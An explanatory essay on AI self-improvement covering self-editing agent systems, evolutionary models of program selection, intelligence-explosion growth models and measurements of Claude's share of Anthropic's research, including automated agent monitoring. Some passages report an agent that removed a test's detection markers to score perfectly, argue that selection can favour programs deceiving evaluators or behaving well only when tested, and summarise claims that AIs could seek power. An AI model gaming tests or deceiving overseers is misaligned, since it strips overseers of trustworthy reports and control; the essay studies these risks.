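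This forms a loop, since Gemini helped make training cheaper for later Gemini models, which can then run AlphaEvolve. But the gain is small. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold per year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves 1 percent every three or four days. The saving also makes the model more intelligent only if developers spend it on more training. Each round of the loop takes months, because AlphaEvolve benefits only once the next model is ready.

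### Successors that can change more of themselves

Systems built since then differ mainly in how they choose agents and how much of themselves they can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a 2025 system that improves its own tools while working on a problem instead of in separate rounds. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026, the evaluators change along with the agents. This could keep the tests difficult as the agents improve, but it makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better agent.

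The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses parents differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine, judging each agent by the combined results of all its descendants so far. An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be, as the two low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent showed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of every agent's descendants could do everything a Gödel machine does. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate this value from the few descendants it has tested.

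*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed another restriction of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents could not change the human-written instructions o1 followed to find the next improvement. Those agents could still become better at improving themselves because both the tests and the self-modification involved writing code. Selecting agents for writing poetry would not have this effect, because writing better poems does not make an agent better at editing programs.

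A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and can edit both. The researchers tested hyperagents on two jobs besides coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds and compared the middle scores on new tasks:

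| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The very large difference between editable and fixed improvers on the paper task may be partly due to formatting. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so much of the early gain may have come from correcting the format, which the fixed improver usually failed to do. The robot task is a more realistic comparison, and on it the fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain. Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had.

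A further experiment tested whether the improvers had become better at improving programs. Hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks were given 50 rounds to produce programs that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The improver was kept fixed during these rounds, so that any gain would come from what it had already learned. The starting improver typically produced no gain, improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced small gains, and those from the hyperagents produced large ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improving part, not from the part that did the tasks. Among other things, the hyperagents had learned to keep notes between rounds and to track which changes had worked.

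This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising test score, because the improver became more productive in a field where nobody had selected it. But the paper states that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents were still fixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang distinguish weak self-improvement, in which performance rises within a fixed framework and returns diminish, from strong self-improvement, in which the ability to improve also rises, possibly without limit. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

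Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also point out that current systems depend on outside tests. When language models revise their answers using only their own judgement, the gains usually stop after a few attempts, and sometimes the answers get worse. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that there might be a threshold of complexity below which machines would build only simpler machines, and above which they could build machines more complex than themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can predict the effects of changing itself. They think current language models are below it. Nobody has measured such a threshold, but a system that could make these predictions would depend less on trial and error.

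### Harris's theory of directed designs

Harris's theory describes what selection does when programs design their successors. In his model of biological evolution, mutations are small, random and about equally likely in either direction. The population eventually reaches a stable mixture in which selection and mutation balance. Programs that design their successors would behave differently, because a successor may have little in common with its designer and later generations may never return to an earlier design.

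Harris therefore represents the possible designs as a tree that grows in one direction. Each program is a branching point, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants. In this model, people control fitness but not which successors a program designs.

Fitness need not rise over time, even though people favour the fitter programs. Harris's simplest example is a tree with a single line, in which program 0 always designs program 1, program 1 always designs program 2, and so on. If their fitness is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, it falls towards zero over the generations. Everyone in a generation runs the same program, so selection has no effect. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero, and the whole change comes from the difference between parents and offspring, which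 is negative in every round.

Fitness along a single line may also never settle. For example, it could be 1 for 2 generations, 2 for the next 4, 1 for the next 16, 2 for the next 256 and 1 for the next 65,536, with later blocks growing just as fast. The average growth factor per generation is about 1.91 after 278 generations and about 1.003 after 65,814. It keeps swinging between 1 and 2 because each block is long enough to outweigh everything before it.

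When a tree has several lines of descent, a program's long-term success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If both start with equal shares of the population, A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation, but B's overtakes it after three and makes up 95 percent of the population after ten. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents by their descendants for the same reason.

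### When fitness does rise

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 0.1. An unlocked program turns at least a tenth of its offspring into locked copies, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.95. They outgrow the unlocked programs and every locked line with a lower fitness, until locked copies of an even better program overtake them. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population.

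A weaker condition is that each program has at least a chance *η* of designing a successor as fit as itself. In the same example, this guarantees only a long-run growth factor of at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and average fitness may keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of unfit programs can reappear even with locked copies.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves much the same purpose as locked copies, since a good agent remains available when its children are worse. This may be why the version without an archive did so poorly. Under Harris's theorem, selection by itself guarantees only that the population makes full use of the best designs its members can reach, and those designs may not be very good. If each machine's successor were only slightly better than the last, and the gains shrank as in Chalmers's series, fitness would still approach its maximum, but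 that maximum would be low.

### Why selection can favour deception

People may allocate computing power according to how useful a program seems. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. The two parts can vary independently. If fitness approaches its maximum, both parts must approach theirs, because a program that fell short in either would have a lower total.

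Suppose capability adds up to 1 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 0.3. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 1, while an equally capable but fully deceptive one has 1.3. If the two start with equal shares of the population and pass on their traits unchanged, the honest line falls to about 7 percent of the population after ten generations. This can happen even if no program intends it and no evaluator prefers deception, as long as deceptive programs receive more resources.

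Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports an example from a side experiment that selected agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

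High average fitness also does not protect against catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one, because selection makes such programs rare but does not prevent them from appearing. The model makes many simplifications, such as assuming that programs do not communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do, and that capability and deception evolve separately. In reality, a more capable system might be better at deceiving people, which would worsen the problem, or evaluators might learn to detect deception, which would reduce it.

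### Whether natural selection among AIs favours harmful traits

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied this kind of reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ, later systems resemble earlier ones, and companies copy and develop some much more than others. In his view, competition between companies and between armed forces could weaken safety measures, leaving selection to determine which systems spread. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so he expects the most successful AI agents to take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wants them to.

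The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Using a framework from Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like the blind process that made wild animals selfish, as intelligent agents do more to plan the variants and choose among them. They compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders also select among heritable variants, but they choose docile, obedient animals. A competitive AI market might similarly reward systems that do what their users want.

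They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dangerous traits if AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for resources among themselves. They therefore disagree with him largely about who will control reproduction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the tests and pay for every round, so it is much closer to a breeding programme than to life in the wild.

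As the domestication argument holds, Lewontin's conditions alone do not seem to imply selfishness, because the environment determines which variants succeed. Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition being so strong that developers cannot select for safety without falling behind. That is a claim about companies and governments, which a theorem about evolution cannot establish.

But domestication works only if breeders can recognise the traits they want. A dog that behaves gently for years is almost certainly gentle, whereas a capable AI system could behave well whenever it detects a test. Harris's result applies even when people control reproduction completely, because selection then favours whatever their evaluations reward. Developers who want obedient systems could therefore breed systems that only appear obedient.

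## AI companies that use their models to build the next models

The self-editing agents improved only the code around a language model, but AI companies can also change the model itself. They use their current models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next ones. This is closer to Good's idea of machines designing machines than anything in biology is. How much it speeds up progress depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next.

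### Folding in evolution's curve

Yudkowsky uses the term "folding in" for the case where a system's own intelligence sets the pace of its improvement, while returns on effort follow the same curve as in evolution. Outside selection supplies the same effort every year, but a self-improving system's effort rises with its intelligence, *I*. If effort is proportional to *I*, folding in multiplies yearly growth by *I*.

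In this table, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year.

| Growth rate | How it can arise | First doubling | *I* after 9 years | *I* after 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*I*/d*t* = *c* | Constant returns, outside effort | 10 years | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| d*I*/d*t* = *cI* | Constant returns, folded in | 6.9 years | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| d*I*/d*t* = *cI*² | Returns that rise with *I*, folded in | 5 years | 10 | 100 |

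The first equation gives a straight line, and the second gives exponential growth, with a doubling every 6.9 years. The third gives hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Intelligence reaches 2 after 5 years and 4 after 7.5, and it passes every finite level before 10 years have passed.

Yudkowsky thinks hominin evolution had constant or moderately rising returns, which would give exponential or faster growth in a system that used its gains to improve itself. His prediction that a self-improving AI will either stall or take off also appears in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), where he argues that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep its improvement at a pace people could follow.

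A commenter objected that *c* can have any value. With the second equation, intelligence doubles every 6.9 years if *c* is 0.1, every eight months if *c* is 1 and every 25 days if *c* is 10, and values in between give intermediate speeds. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that human timescales are a small part of what is possible, just as temperatures people can survive are rare in the universe. But a self-improving AI would not start at a random pace because, as another commenter pointed out, people do all the work of improving it at first, and it depends on the human economy for some time afterwards.

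### A test for feedback

Almost every technology helps to produce more technology, so the hard part is measuring how strong the loop is. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) offers a test. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments, so his income rises by half a percent and then stays there. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holdings double about every 18 years. Giving him an extra $10,000 would distinguish the two cases, because he would earn more from it each year only if he reinvests.

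Yudkowsky applies the same test to engineers who design computer chips. At the time, computing power doubled about every 18 months. If the engineers received computers from ten years in the future, without learning how they worked, he would expect the next doubling to take perhaps 17 months. A commenter disagreed, because engineers need powerful computers to simulate new chips before making them. Yudkowsky replied that they could connect many older machines instead.

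The result would be very different if the engineers were simulations running on the chips they designed. After six doublings in chip speed, they would think and work 64 times faster, so a problem that needed ten years of their thought would take 57 days in the outside world. If chip speed grows exponentially with the engineers' own working time, it follows the third equation in calendar time. Yudkowsky does not consider this realistic. The economist Robin Hanson commented that the model leaves out factors that even the simplest standard growth models include.

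An AI company is somewhere between these two groups of engineers, because its models do part of the research and people do the rest. It could measure how much a newer model speeds up the research by giving one team the newest model and a similar team last year's, and comparing how quickly each improves the same system. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of this, because people might have written that code almost as quickly.

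### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky also describes feedback using the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics. In a reactor, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

For AI research, *k* could be the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible, assuming all are the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds two. Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent has the same ratio. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches ten. Feedback can therefore multiply the results of human research tenfold and still be too weak to continue without people.

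The first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. The doubling took two minutes because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Shorter rounds can thus make growth 1,200 times faster at the same *k*.

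Changes to an AI's software can take effect quickly, whereas a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires *k* to be well above 1 for the quick changes alone. To show the advantage of quick reinvestment, he compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows 0.1 percent an hour. The second would grow about 6,300-fold over the year.

Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. Unlike uranium, an intelligent system might look for ways around an obstacle. Fermi could also calculate in advance when his reactor would become self-sustaining, because he understood neutrons and uranium, but Yudkowsky says people lack a comparable understanding of how hard minds are to improve.

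### Why the length of a round matters

The growth equations assume that each improvement immediately contributes to the next one. In practice, a company has to develop and train a model before the model can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this delay rules out some kinds of growth.

If the third equation applies once a year instead of continuously, each year's model adds 0.1 × *I*² to the intelligence of the next. Intelligence is then only 6.1 after ten years, when the continuous version has become infinite. It reaches about 16,000 after fifteen years and 26 million after sixteen, but it never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

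Intelligence can grow without limit before a fixed date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in before it. Infinitely many fit if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the rounds become arbitrarily short. Ord calls unlimited growth before a fixed date singular, and proves that it occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit over the rounds.

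The size of each improvement has little effect on whether growth is singular. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power of *A*, and growth is enormous but not singular. In another, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to capability, yet growth is singular. The second process is much slower by ordinary measures, but its infinitely many rounds finish in about 100 units of time.

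Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can redesign the program around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as machines shortened the generations, and settle into a faster exponential once the generations could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as capability approached a limit.

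Such an explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would happen every year. Ord's result undermines forecasts of infinite growth by a certain date, but it does not rule out growth too fast for people to manage.

About 200,000 generations of 25 years each passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*. An AI company that released a major model every six months would complete 50 rounds in one human generation, but would need 100,000 years to complete 200,000. Fast progress in AI therefore requires each round to achieve much more than a generation of selection did. A better model can also write and test code for its successor faster, whereas greater intelligence did not shorten hominin generations. Among primates, larger brains tend to go with a longer youth.

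### Whether research becomes harder too quickly

In the 2024 version of his paper, Thorstad argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong claim with weak evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite him on this point and expect that frictions would normally slow such growth long before it became infinite.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky accepts that in many fields, exponentially growing investment seems to produce roughly constant progress each year. He suspects that social factors make additional researchers less effective, but also mentions that later science may be harder.

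Ord describes how economists model this, using an equation from Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. If *λ* is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. A positive *β* means ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

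If AI systems do all the research and *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power, doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computing power, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. *A* then increases at a rate proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). Its growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is larger than *β*, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if *λ* is smaller.

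Bloom's figure allows a rough estimate of *β* relative to *λ* for chips. Density rose about a millionfold over the period, at a fairly steady percentage per year, while research effort rose 18-fold. In Jones's equation, steady percentage growth requires 18^*λ* to equal 1,000,000^*β*, so *β* is only about a fifth of *λ*. Chip research became much harder, but chips improved far more than the difficulty increased. If researchers' productivity had risen as fast as chip density, progress would have accelerated.

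This calculation answers only the simplest version of Thorstad's objection. Chip research also needs factories and experiments, which do not multiply when software becomes more efficient. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, not in intelligence. A million copies of a system that cannot solve a problem might still fail to solve it.

Thorstad also argues that exponential improvements in hardware have led to only linear improvements in performance. In chess, for example, ratings have risen roughly linearly as computing power multiplied. But Ord points out that the rating scale is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

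Progress in chess also came from better software, not only faster hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with the later program Rybka. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. Rybka reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95 percent, so Rybka's better software more than made up for having a fifth of the computing power. These replies show that the chess record does not prove diminishing returns, but they don't establish that returns to AI research are good, because neither ratings nor odds measure the ability to design a better chess program.

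### How much AI research Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development. On CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models' success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But a research team using such a model could still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

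Evidence from inside a company is more direct. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's Claude models now produce most of the code behind their own development. But code is only one part of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, and its upper levels are:

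- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

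The rise does not mean that research became 26 percent faster. If the index measured working time and the tasks Claude led took no time, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast, provided everything else stayed the same. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks and wait for results, or larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work.

A threshold can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model becomes slightly more reliable, many tasks may move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, although people save only a little more effort on each. Conversely, large gains in speed at AL3 could leave the share of tasks at AL4 unchanged.

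Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two problems: the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems help to evaluate work that AI produced. A company that wanted to appear advanced or cautious could also choose definitions that suited it. Repeating the measurement over time with the same method would reduce this problem.

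### Checks from outside

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research with access to extensive private data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. METR also reports that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it.

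A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

More data would help, but it might not settle whether an intelligence explosion is beginning. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

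Ord gives a mathematical reason for this difficulty. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Ord recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests that governments could require companies to report them.

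### How a company chooses and tests changes

AI companies differ most clearly from natural selection in where changes come from. A researcher or a model can read the results of a failed experiment, work out a likely cause and propose a change that addresses it, whereas mutations are not directed at fixing earlier failures. But people still set the priorities. A model at AL4 works from a person's general instruction, and a model at AL5 would also choose the problem.

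Companies use experiments, automatic tests and human judgement to decide which changes to keep. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the remaining parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. Suppose writing code takes 60 percent of a project's time and checking it takes 40 percent. Making the writing ten times faster makes the whole project 2.2 times as fast. If the writing took no time at all, the project would be 2.5 times as fast.

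Models could do more of the checking too. Anthropic already uses automatic monitors for the safety of its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent cases. People could not monitor this many agents without automation, but this means they rely on AI to decide which cases they see.

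Research results are harder to check than code. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI came from training on problems whose answers a program can verify. He thinks performance could level off where no such test exists, even with unlimited computing power. In that case, a model might propose a thousand promising research directions, but people would have to choose among them.

An improved model seems to help more with building the next one, whereas better brains did not produce better mutations. Claude led far more of the work in August than in February, while the people it worked with had changed little. This is evidence that a better model contributes more, but it doesn't show that each round contributes more than the last, since a company can have real feedback with *k* well below 1.

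### Experiments, chips and energy

Even a perfect researcher has to wait for some results. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* compared an AI to physicists, who need a particle accelerator to test their theories. AI companies similarly need computing power, because they can test many ideas about training only by training a model.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that this limit is weaker for post-training improvements, which make an existing model more useful after its main training run. Many of these mainly require researchers with good ideas, so a large supply of AI researchers could speed them up without a matching increase in computing power. This is a good reply for improvements that take little computing power to test, but it is less convincing for a new design whose advantages appear only in a very large model.

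Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of what they call effective compute into three factors, which shows what faster research could change. Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on computing power grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have the same effect as another threefold increase. These factors multiply to raise effective compute about 11-fold per year.

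AI researchers can affect algorithms most directly. If they doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold per year. An increase that used to take a year would take a little over eight months. That would be a large change for the industry, but it would not come close to doubling the overall pace. A larger speedup would require faster progress in hardware or even faster growth in spending, which depend on factories, energy supplies and investors.

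The Decoder attributes three scenarios to Anthropic. In the first, energy and chip shortages slow progress, or the exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people still control the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario and considers a slowdown unlikely because it sees no sign of one.

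However, the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence. On the standard S-shaped curve, when a quantity is at 1 percent of its upper limit, its relative growth rate is only 1 percent lower than it would be without a limit. Measurements of AI progress are too noisy to show such a small difference. Fewer than six doublings later, the quantity reaches half its limit, and its relative growth rate has fallen by about half.
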